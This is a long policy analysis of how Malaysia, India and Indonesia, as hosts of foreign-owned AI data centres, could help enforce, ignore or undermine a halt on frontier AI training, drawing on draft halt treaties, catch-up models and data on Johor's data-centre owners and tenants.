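# Malaysia, India and Indonesia as data-centre hosts in an AI halt

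## What a halt would ask of countries that host foreign data centres

Malaysia, India and Indonesia host a fast-growing number of data centres. Foreign firms own or rent many of them, and some of the centres hold the specialised chips, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia, used to train and run advanced AI. None of the three countries is a military ally of the United States or China, and none is obliged to follow either power's decisions about AI. If the United States led a halt to the most advanced AI work, the three governments could help enforce it, ignore it, or take in the business that other countries had given up.

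A halt is a government order to stop training AI systems above a stated level of computing power, and possibly to stop running them as well. Training is the computation that produces a model, and for the largest models it occupies many thousands of chips for months. Running a model means using it after training, whether to answer a question or to work through a customer's task. An emergency halt would take effect within hours or days, before governments could negotiate a treaty. No government has ordered a halt, so any claim about how a host country (the country where a data centre is located, whoever owns or uses it) would behave in one is inferred from other cases.

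Foreign data centres complicate a halt because their users can be in another country. Through remote access, an engineer in Shanghai or San Francisco can use chips in Johor, the Malaysian state just north of Singapore, without importing any. If American sites stopped and Malaysian ones did not, developers with machines in Malaysia would carry on, and developers who had lost their American capacity would have a reason to look for some there. Both are forms of leakage, which is computing that continues, or moves to a host country, while others observe a halt.

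How much leakage a halt could tolerate depends on its purpose. A halt of a few weeks to examine one dangerous model might work despite considerable leakage, but a year-long halt probably would not if Chinese firms kept training on rented chips. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

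### Who can stop a machine

A data centre's operator runs the building, its power and its cooling. There are usually several tenants, who rent space or computing power. Under colocation, the tenants install their own machines. A hyperscaler, meaning a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, often builds and runs its own data centres and owns the chips in them. The other parties that could act to stop an AI system are the chip supplier, the electricity company and the host government. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude and assume that the party is willing to act.

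| Party | What it can do | How fast | Whose law it obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Withhold new chips, spare parts, repairs and software updates | Months, as machines break or age | Its home country's; for Nvidia, US law |
| Tenant | End the computation | Minutes | Its home country's, and the host country's for its local business |
| Operator | Cut power, cooling or network to a tenant's machines | Minutes to hours | The host country's, and its parent company's if it has a foreign parent |
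| Electricity company | Disconnect the whole site | A day or more, if the site has backup generators | The host country's |
| Host government | Order any party on its soil to act | Hours with emergency powers, months if it needs a new law | Its own, and the treaties it has joined |

Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, and an installed chip keeps working whether or not Nvidia approves of the customer. The company can withhold only future supplies and support. Large installations do need constant repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware faults. But a site with a good stock of spares could run for months without help, which is far too long in an emergency. Some American lawmakers now want a "kill switch", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights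 on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but it would keep certain AI companies able to stop their own systems after a breach and would give a chipmaker no power over its customers' machines.

The tenant can act fastest and most precisely. Developers save copies of a half-trained model at regular intervals, so a willing tenant can end a run in minutes and lose little work. But it can restart nearly as quickly, and somebody would have to keep checking. Often only the tenant knows what the machines are doing. A colocation operator can guess from electricity use and network traffic that a large training run is under way, but it cannot tell how large the model is. If an order covers only training above a threshold, and the tenant denies doing any, the operator can in practice only cut the tenant off entirely or leave it alone. Cutting off a customer breaches the contract unless local law excuses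 it, so most operators would want a written order from their own government first.

Disconnecting a site from the grid is cruder still. It shuts down every tenant, including any bank with servers there, and only after the backup generators run out of fuel. The electricity company is on the list mainly because of who controls it. The Indonesian state owns the national utility, PLN, and Malaysian state funds hold large stakes in Tenaga Nasional, so in those two countries asking the power company is close to asking the government. India has a mix of state-owned and private distributors.

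The host government has no direct means of shutting down the machines, but it has authority over everyone in the country who does. It can order a tenant's local staff to end a run, or an operator to cut the power to a row of machines. But it may lack a law that allows such orders, and it may not know which chips are in which hall of which building, or who is using them.

American law binds American companies wherever they do business, and US export rules continue to apply to an American chip after its sale, so a Malaysian owner may need Washington's permission to resell one. Against a foreign company with no American parent, however, Washington can only impose penalties. It can fine the company, cut off new supplies, or place it on the Entity List, a US list of foreign parties that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a licence. These penalties give an owner a reason to switch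 off a data centre, but someone in the building or with access to its network still has to do it.

If an American hyperscaler owned a data centre in Malaysia and the chips inside it, a US halt order would go to the company's headquarters, and engineers there would end the computations over the network. The Malaysian government would not need to do anything. It could object, or even forbid the company to comply, much as the European Union has since 1996 forbidden its own companies to comply with certain US sanctions. But officials who wanted to keep the machines running would need software and credentials that the company controls from the United States.

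At the other site, a Malaysian company owns the building and the chips and rents them to a Chinese firm. Neither is an American company, so the US order does not bind them on that ground. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese firms that rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. A breach would expose the owner to penalties. But the Chinese firm answers to Beijing, and the Malaysian company answers to Kuala Lumpur. If the Chinese firm wants to keep training and Beijing does not object, the Malaysian government has the clearest power to end the run that week.

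### Three kinds of halt

How much a host government would have to do depends on who orders the halt. The United States could act alone. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, September 2026). The campaign group Irreplaceable goes further and advocates halting all development of frontier AI, the industry's term for the most capable systems, AP reports.

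A US-only halt would stop American firms at home and, if the order extended that far, abroad. It would create no legal duty for Malaysia, India or Indonesia. Their governments would receive a request, perhaps backed by a threat to chip supplies. They would have an obvious objection, which is that evicting a Chinese tenant from Johor would achieve little if the same firm kept training in China. Washington could answer that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which AsiaOne describes as second-tier, so rented machines abroad may be among the best a Chinese firm can get, and losing them could hurt it disproportionately. It is doubtful that this would persuade a host government, because the argument is at least as much about rivalry with China as about safety.

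In a joint US-Chinese halt, each government would order its own firms to stop. Both imaginary sites would then stop work without any decision by the Malaysian government, provided that Beijing's order covered Chinese firms abroad and that Beijing meant it. The host would still have to deal with machines that local companies use for themselves, tenants from third countries, and companies that conceal who their customers are. It also couldn't soften pressure from one power by turning to the other, as countries that deal with both usually can, because both would be asking for the same thing.

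The UN Security Council could also mandate a halt. Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out the Council's decisions, so the three countries would have a legal duty to comply whether or not they had agreed to a halt. This would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members. The United States and China are permanent members, so both would have to at least tolerate the mandate. When they do, the Council can move quickly. In August 1990 it imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait. Each government would still have to issue domestic orders to carry out the mandate, and India has had a statute for this since 1947. Researchers have also drafted halt treaties, which include provisions for countries that don't join.

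### Three non-aligned countries

A non-aligned country has no alliance binding it to the United States or China and deals with both. The term comes from the Cold War. India and Indonesia helped found the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961, and Malaysia joined in 1970. All three now also take part in BRICS, a group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. India has been a member from the start, Indonesia became a full member in January 2025, and Malaysia is a partner country, which ranks below full membership.

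Malaysia, India and Indonesia have also joined American projects. In November 2023 all three signed the supply-chain agreement of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a US-led trade initiative, and in February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing the supply of chips and other AI inputs. Indian officials also describe their policy as multi-alignment, which means working closely with several powers on different subjects, whereas the older policy of non-alignment meant keeping a distance from blocs. This could matter in a halt, because a multi-aligned government can join an American effort on one subject without conceding anything on others. None of these memberships obliges a government to shut a data centre at the request of the United States.

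Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December 2026 that the US administration was not making countries in the region face an "existential choice" between Washington and Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He was talking about the military balance, but a US-only halt that required host governments to cut off Chinese tenants would put some strain on that assurance.

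### The position in December 2026

Some of the most prominent people asking for slower AI development are building AI themselves, and they are not asking for a halt. Anthropic seemed close to asking for one in June 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) reported that the company wanted developers to set up a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down or temporarily pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. It argued for a slower pace and legal speed limits instead. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

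Pacing and halting differ less than Amodei's wording suggests. WPXI reports that the law he wants would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A data centre in the middle of training such a model would therefore have to stop.

OpenAI took a similar position on the same day. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September while it worked on safety and security, and accepted what it called a "real competitive cost". The pause is evidence that a developer can stop its own work when it chooses to,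 but it isn't evidence about developers that prefer to continue.

President Donald Trump opposes making any of this law. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that in September he dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax". The accord he signed with six technology executives later that month is voluntary. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred word for AI in general. But VOA also quotes him as saying "we have to be careful".

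Congress may press Trump to act. Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They can pass a bill if the Senate's rules on debate allow it to come to a vote, but they lack the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers also disagree on what a bill should contain. A US-led halt before the next presidential election would therefore probably require Trump to change his mind. A serious incident is most likely to change it, and would then leave little time to consult the Malaysian or Indonesian government.

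Beijing has also rejected the slowdown. Mint reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about the American calls on 14 September, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-backed *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI. But Amodei had also called for tighter controls on exports to China, and ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents the ministry's reply as an answer to those proposed curbs. It is unknown how China would respond to a slowdown that bound both countries equally. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's leader, Xi Jinping, told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but the quoted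 remarks include no offer to stop training.

The United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two sides' published texts, which appear side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except for the vocabulary Trump used.

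Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear in September which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The details were still open on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. AsiaOne's and VOA's reports on the Shenzhen meeting did not mention whether the November exchange had taken place. The channel is also strictly bilateral, so Malaysia would take no part in the conversation even if a model trained on chips in Johor caused the incident.

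The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced one understanding on AI, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve it. It became public when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The understanding places no limit on training and no obligations on host countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and AsiaOne lists tariffs as the unfinished business.

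## What proposed halt agreements say about countries that do not join

The most detailed of the draft halt treaties sets out the obligations a country would take on by joining and the consequences it would face for refusing. Such treaties suit a long halt better than an emergency one, because in an emergency a host government would get a phone call before it saw any treaty text.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back superintelligence until it can be built safely, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They concede that the political will for their agreement does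 not exist. Their draft divides countries into parties, which have joined, and non-parties, which have not. It has no separate rules for host countries, so readers must infer how it would affect a data-centre operator in Johor.

### Terms for a country that joins

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes and bans any run above 10²⁴, a one followed by 24 zeros. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as many, so developers would have to train new general-purpose models with far fewer operations than they already use. Further training of an existing model may use at most 10²³ operations. Runs below 10²² need no permission, but a developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ must submit its code and data for review and may start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve in writing.

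A data-centre operator in Johor could keep tenants that only run existing models. Tenants that train models would have to stay within the limits, and American and Chinese officials inside the building could each refuse permission for a medium-sized training run. Malaysian officials would have no equivalent role, although Malaysia could add stricter rules of its own.

The chip limits are measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Any connected group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that the government has declared to the coalition's technical agency. That would cover almost every commercial AI data hall in Johor. Each government has 120 days to find these clusters, move the scattered ones into declared sites and submit a register with locations and, where available, serial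 numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days.

Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. But moving any AI chip requires 14 days' notice and the agency's approval, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the agency has certified its destruction. An operator with thousands of machines would be doing this paperwork constantly. A colocation operator may not know the serial numbers of its tenants' chips, so Malaysia would probably have to place the reporting duty on tenants as well.

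Inspectors would then monitor how the chips are used, continuously and on site. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use or check a tenant's declared computations by repeating them. The agency could also restrict the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. The draft also allows for a remote switch that would let the coalition's council disable chips. If inspectors could not establish what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to power them off. An operator that had broken no rule could therefore lose a data hall's revenue because inspectors had no reliable way to verify what its chips were doing.

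If the council suspects a hidden site, the country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. It could face up to 20 of these challenge inspections a year, though it can reject individual inspectors.

An appendix proposes dealing with the largest clusters first. It also estimates how quickly a cluster could reach the training ban's limit, assuming its chips run at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format.

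| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When authorities should have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | A little over a day | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the agreement's own 120-day deadline, but small clusters matter least. The second row matters most for a host. A tenant with 10,000 H100-equivalents could pass the limit in little more than a day, so a government that took a week to decide whether to admit inspectors might be too late even if it agreed.

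### Terms for a country that refuses

Under the draft's first article, only parties may own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, could contribute to superintelligence. A treaty binds only countries that consent to it, so for non-parties this article is a warning about what the parties intend to do.

Parties would first restrict what they sell to a non-party. They would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment for making them, and would need authorisation to sell it other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Staying out of the agreement could therefore disrupt far more of Malaysia's economy than its data centres.

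A non-party's companies could still rent chips in party countries, under the same monitoring as other users, although Scher and colleagues mention banning such rentals as a possible further step. In Johor, by contrast, the renters are mostly foreign companies using machines in Malaysia. The draft addresses that arrangement in its research ban, which forbids parties from assisting prohibited research, including by hosting it. The commentary gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Each party must also prevent training above the limit by any entity "within its jurisdiction". If that phrase covers companies abroad, China, as a party, would have to stop a Chinese tenant in Johor from doing such training, whether or not Malaysia had joined.

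If a project continues anyway, the parties could impose trade restrictions, sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures fail, the draft authorises cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes, explicitly including against projects in countries that have not joined. It forbids annexation, and the council would review whether each action was necessary and proportionate.

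A commercial data centre could easily fall under these provisions. The draft presumes that unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a tenant training another model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would qualify without proof of its intentions. The parties must try the milder measures first only "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations", so a host is not guaranteed gradual escalation in the kind of halt most likely to catch it unprepared.

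The parties promise not to retaliate against each other for such actions, but Malaysia would have made no such promise. The draft bases the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which most governments read as a right to answer an armed attack, or at most an imminent one. A training run is neither, on any ordinary reading. A strike on Johor seems unlikely anyway, since it could destroy American and Chinese property a short distance from Singapore. Sanctions and sabotage are more believable threats, and an order to the tenant from its own government would be simpler than either.

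### The expectation that hosts will sign

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) is about how and when a halt should end. It assumes that the NATO countries and China sign a limit on training much like the one above, while some states with much less ability to develop frontier AI, though still enough to matter, may stay out. Malaysia, India and Indonesia are not in NATO, so all three could be among the states that stay out.

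Finke presents this as the pessimistic case. He thinks it more likely that every state able to house frontier AI development would sign. The risks threaten all of humanity, including people in countries that develop no AI, so he expects the signatories to put pressure on the rest. Scher and colleagues similarly expect the United States and China to bring in nearly every other state, some of them reluctantly, by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where these offers fail.

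Both predictions explain why the great powers would apply pressure, but they explain less about why a particular government would give way. They also depend on China pressing for the same thing as the United States. Finke's description of the outsiders also fits data-centre hosts badly. Malaysia has little capacity of its own to develop a frontier model, but its foreign tenants can bring the researchers, the code and often the chips.

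Finke treats reputation and trade as reasons for signatories to keep their word. He assumes that they cannot switch off one another's machines, so a signatory that cheats mainly risks its reputation. A good reputation is worth more if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which he considers uncertain. The argument does not apply directly to a host country that never signed, because it has no promise to break. Concern for its reputation could even make such a host less willing to enforce a halt, since a country that earns money from foreign data centres wants investors to believe that it will not evict them when another government asks.

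A host country that does not sign could also undermine the agreement for those that do. Finke recommends letting any signatory withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He gives the example of a non-signatory that was once far behind but now has enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so if signatories gave notice when construction began, they would be free to resume by the time the new one opened. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

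Johor complicates this calculation because the notice period is based on construction time, and many of Johor's buildings, power connections and chips are already in place. A tenant could switch suitable machines from running models to training them within days, while the signatories would remain bound for most of the four-month notice period. Finke acknowledges that construction could become faster and that monitoring could change the estimate.

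### Computing power that grows during a halt

During a halt, companies could keep installing chips to run existing models. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows why this makes cheating easier over time. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both halt, and then the follower secretly resumes. It advances through its own research and by picking up methods the leader has already developed (diffusion).

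If the speed of the follower's own research stays constant, the time it needs to draw level is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. More computing power raises a, so T falls even though G has not changed.

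Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which makes it 16 times larger after two years. In his model, research speeds up only with the square root of computing power, so the follower's own research becomes four times as fast. When the full calculation includes the growth in computing power during the catch-up period, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day of the halt, 8.61 months if it starts after one year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

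The leader therefore has less and less time to discover the project and respond, and it must pay for more monitoring to deter such a project. In Gan's main example, with a planned halt of 36 months, both countries find the monitoring worth its cost only until month 18.9. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a violation, that date comes earlier, at month 10.9. Gan chose many of these inputs for illustration and does not offer the dates as forecasts, so the direction of the effect is much more reliable than the number of months.

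The model does not include a third country that hosts either side's machines, so applying it to Malaysia, India or Indonesia is an inference. Whether chips in these countries would shorten the time depends first on whether the supply keeps growing. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, parties would stop selling AI chips to a non-signing host. If the embargo held, the host's stock would age and shrink, and the mechanism would not operate there. It would still operate in signatory countries, because they could keep buying chips.

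Embargoes do not stop every shipment, however. The same paper estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If the United States halted alone, China would also have no duty to withhold its own chips from anyone.

A host's existing chips could matter even if it added no more. Suppose China had joined the halt, inspectors were monitoring its data centres at home, and a Chinese company secretly trained on rented chips in a country that had refused inspections. In Gan's model, doubling the computing power of the follower, here China, has the same effect as six months of growth. If the rented chips doubled the computing power China could use for secret research, it would catch up in 10.25 months instead of 12. Quadrupling it would cut this to 8.61 months. Whether Johor could make that much difference depends on its capacity and on how much computing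 power China could hide at home.

In an emergency halt, the problem would be the chips already installed on the first day. Growth would hardly matter, because at Gan's rate computing power would increase by only about 17 per cent in six weeks, and research speed by about 8 per cent.

His account of deterrence also fits an openly defiant host poorly, because it relies on the chance of catching a secret project, after which the other country restarts its own development. A government that has publicly refused to join has less to hide. If the United States resumed training because of a data centre in Malaysia, it would also be giving up its own halt, although Finke's withdrawal clause would permit roughly this. It would more likely press the Malaysian government to close the site, and the weeks spent on that would use up part of the same response time.

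### Threats, payment or a share in the decision

A halt needs some cooperation from host governments even if they never sign the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that verification requires some participation from the countries under inspection. Inspectors can start counting chips with today's methods, but only if they have access to the data centres. Chips that report their own location could reduce the need for cooperation, but they would need better protection against tampering.

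Scher and Thiergart also point out that verification is easier when computing power is concentrated in a few countries, because fewer governments have to cooperate. The growth of data centres in Malaysia, India and Indonesia makes verification harder by adding governments that could refuse to cooperate. The sites don't have to be enormous to matter, since developers may increasingly be able to split one training run across several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

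The drafts rely heavily on threats, and one objection is that coercion would drive hosts towards Chinese suppliers. A government that expected to lose access to Nvidia chips could order from Huawei, and would then be less exposed to American pressure in future. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this objection, but China would be a party to their agreement, so the ban on supplying non-parties would apply to Chinese companies too. Finke also assumes that China signs.

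That is a good answer for a joint halt, apart from smuggling and any secret Chinese exports, but not for a halt that only the United States observes. Even in that case, China might have few good chips to spare for Johor, since its own companies rent American chips abroad. The objection is therefore stronger as a prediction about the next several years than about the first weeks of a halt, when neither an American embargo nor a Chinese offer would change much because the chips are already in Johor.

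Payment gets less attention in the drafts. The appendix by Scher and colleagues suggests that governments could buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity for owners who move them to monitored sites. Under colocation, the tenant owns the chips, so that money might go to a company from China or the United States while the Johor operator lost a customer. The appendix proposes no compensation for host governments that lose investment. Malaysia would at least not have to contribute to the regular budget, which the members of the coalition's council would pay.

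The larger inducement is that a country that joins can keep its chips, run existing models on them and buy more. This could be worth a great deal to a host that mainly sells computing power for running models, while a host with many training customers would lose more. For a short halt, direct payment looks more practical than the lack of attention to it in the drafts suggests. The United States could offer to cover six weeks' rent on an idle data hall, which would be much easier to agree on than decades of compensation.

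The draft offers other countries little say in decisions. Its council would start with two members, the United States and China. They alone could approve challenge inspections and amend the agreement, and their amendments would bind every other party. Other countries could make recommendations, join some discussions by invitation and attend a conference every three years. The council could lower the limit of 16 H100-equivalents to eight, a figure the commentary mentions, without Malaysia's consent. To leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable all its covered chips, and it would then face the same threats as any other non-party.

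The paper compares its proposed council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But that board has 35 members, most of them countries without nuclear weapons, and India has long had a seat. The paper justifies a small council on the grounds that it can act quickly and that American and Chinese participation is indispensable. It leaves room for more members, particularly states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. A large data-centre host could claim such leverage, but the draft gives it no right to a seat.

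Finke gives more weight to countries' loss of control. He argues that governments are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and he ranks sovereignty above ease of verification when he compares ways of ending a halt. He would have all signatories agree on the conditions for relaxing the limits. If that proved too difficult, he would consider letting a subset of them decide, which could leave hosts without a say, as in the other draft.

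The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a model for parts of the superintelligence draft, provides some evidence on whether countries accept unequal terms. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Malaysia and Indonesia joined, but India has refused for more than half a century, largely because of that inequality. This suggests that access to technology and pressure from both powers might be enough to persuade Malaysia and Indonesia to join a halt agreement, while India would probably want a seat on the council. The comparison is imperfect because Malaysia and Indonesia had no nuclear arsenals to give up, but both now have data centres that earn money.

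The commentary by Scher and colleagues also mentions an option that would give hosts a stronger position. Countries could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Scher and colleagues did not include this option in the text of their proposed agreement. This arrangement would make the host a custodian of the machines and give both powers a reason to consult it before a crisis.

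## Johor's data centres: owners, tenants and computing capacity

How much Malaysia could undermine a halt, or ask in return for supporting one, depends on the chips in its data centres. Nobody has published a reliable count of these chips, so estimates have to start from electricity, which the authorities measure, and from what people in the industry say about the tenants.

### Why companies built in Johor

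Malay Mail's *Power play* (2026) reports that Singapore allowed no new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because it was short of land and power, and that companies began building across the border instead. Singapore still rations capacity. A round of applications that closed in March 2026 offered only 200 megawatts (MW) for the whole country, according to The Nation's *ASEAN races to attract data-centre investment as spending nears US$30bn* (2026), while some campuses in Johor are that large on their own.

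Johor had cheap land and electricity. Malaysia's industrial electricity tariffs are half of Singapore's or less, according to ServerNews' *По бумагам всё чисто*, a Russian summary of reporting by Taiwan's DigiTimes. Permits also came quickly. According to The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*, the ratings agency S&P found that Malaysia's fast-track scheme can approve a power supply in as little as 12 months, against three to five years in other large Asia-Pacific hubs. Princeton Digital Group, a Singaporean operator, had the first phase of its Johor site running within a year.

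A data centre in Johor is close enough to Singapore to serve users there with almost no delay. Empyrion Digital (2025), another Singaporean developer, promises customers several separate fibre routes between its new Johor campus and its data centre in Singapore. Low delay matters for running models, because a user is waiting for the answer, but much less for training, which can happen anywhere with enough power and the right chips.

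Access to chips was a large part of Johor's appeal to Chinese companies. The United States has barred them from buying the most advanced chips since 2022, but until November 2026 its rules did not generally stop them from renting those chips abroad. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. Such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China (*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, as published in The Irish Times, 2025).

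Johor has since become more selective. The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output* reports that a committee of 20 state and federal agencies has vetted proposals since April 2024, and that a state minister told the assembly Johor's data centres had asked for 73 million litres of water a day and received permission for 21 million. The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit 'time to power' bottleneck* cites an industry report that found the state rejected up to 30 per cent of new applications in 2025. Johor's government can therefore refuse a data centre, but the committee examines water, power and efficiency, and nothing in its published remit covers what the computers are used for.

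### Approved sites and running machines

The largest published figure for the size of Malaysia's data-centre industry is more than 20 times the smallest, mainly because the figures cover data centres at different stages of construction. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Measure, for all of Malaysia | Figure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sites, November 2026 | 117 | Includes sites still under construction or not yet started |
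| Operating sites, November 2026 | 55 | Open, though not necessarily full |
| Maximum demand | About 23.5 GW | The power all 117 sites could draw if finished and full |
| Secured supply | 12.3 GW | Planned capacity with an electricity supply arranged |
| Current capacity | About 1.4 GW | An industry estimate |
| Power actually drawn, 2025 | 0.85 GW | What data centres used, out of 1.55 GW approved for them |

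The maximum demand figure of 23.5 GW comes from the trade minister, Johari Ghani, as reported in The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026). It exceeds the 22.5 GW that the energy ministry expects the whole country to need in 2027. The ministry expects data centres to take 11 per cent of that, or about 2.5 GW, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. That would still be a steep rise from today's level.

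Some of the planned capacity may never be built. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, and that up to half the capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen" under the new US rules. Malaysia now fines operators that use too little of what they reserved. A site can also take years to fill. Empyrion's campus is designed for just over 200 MW and has an initial power allocation of 145 MW, but the company planned to open only the first of its five 40 MW buildings by the end of 2026.

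Johor's share is less certain. By one count, it has roughly 60 per cent of Malaysia's data centres, and it has 16 of the 27 projects a federal task force had approved by July, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026). But the state minister counted only 19 in operation in November, about a third of the national total of 55. The 60 per cent figure probably includes sites that have not opened yet.

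The machines already running matter most for a halt. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) gives the counts of approved and operating sites and reports that Malaysia is drafting a law that would require operators to declare how many AI chips they have imported. Until that law passes, the unofficial figure of 1.4 GW is the most useful starting point, although it describes capacity more than consumption.

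### Who owns the buildings

American hyperscalers are building heavily in Malaysia. Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft are among the main clients of the Malaysian construction companies that Kenanga Investment Bank's analysts follow. Where one of these hyperscalers owns both the building and the chips, a US halt order would take effect through its headquarters.

Garcia Herrero (2026), an economist at the French investment bank Natixis, estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that companies built only 16 per cent of South-East Asia's data centres for their own use. The other 84 per cent is colocation. In the United States, companies built 48 per cent of capacity for their own use.

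Two of the largest colocation operators, DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, together hold 35 per cent of the capacity of the region's ten largest. DayOne, based in Singapore, began in 2022 as the overseas arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company, according to Asia Times. Bain Capital, an American investment firm, backs Bridge. According to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026), Natixis links both operators to China mainly through their customers, since ByteDance is reportedly the largest tenant of each.

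AirTrunk, which has ties to the American investment firm Blackstone, has more than 420 MW in Malaysia. YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, rents space to several international customers, including American hyperscalers, and is one of Nvidia's cloud partners. NTT of Japan also has a data centre in Johor, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

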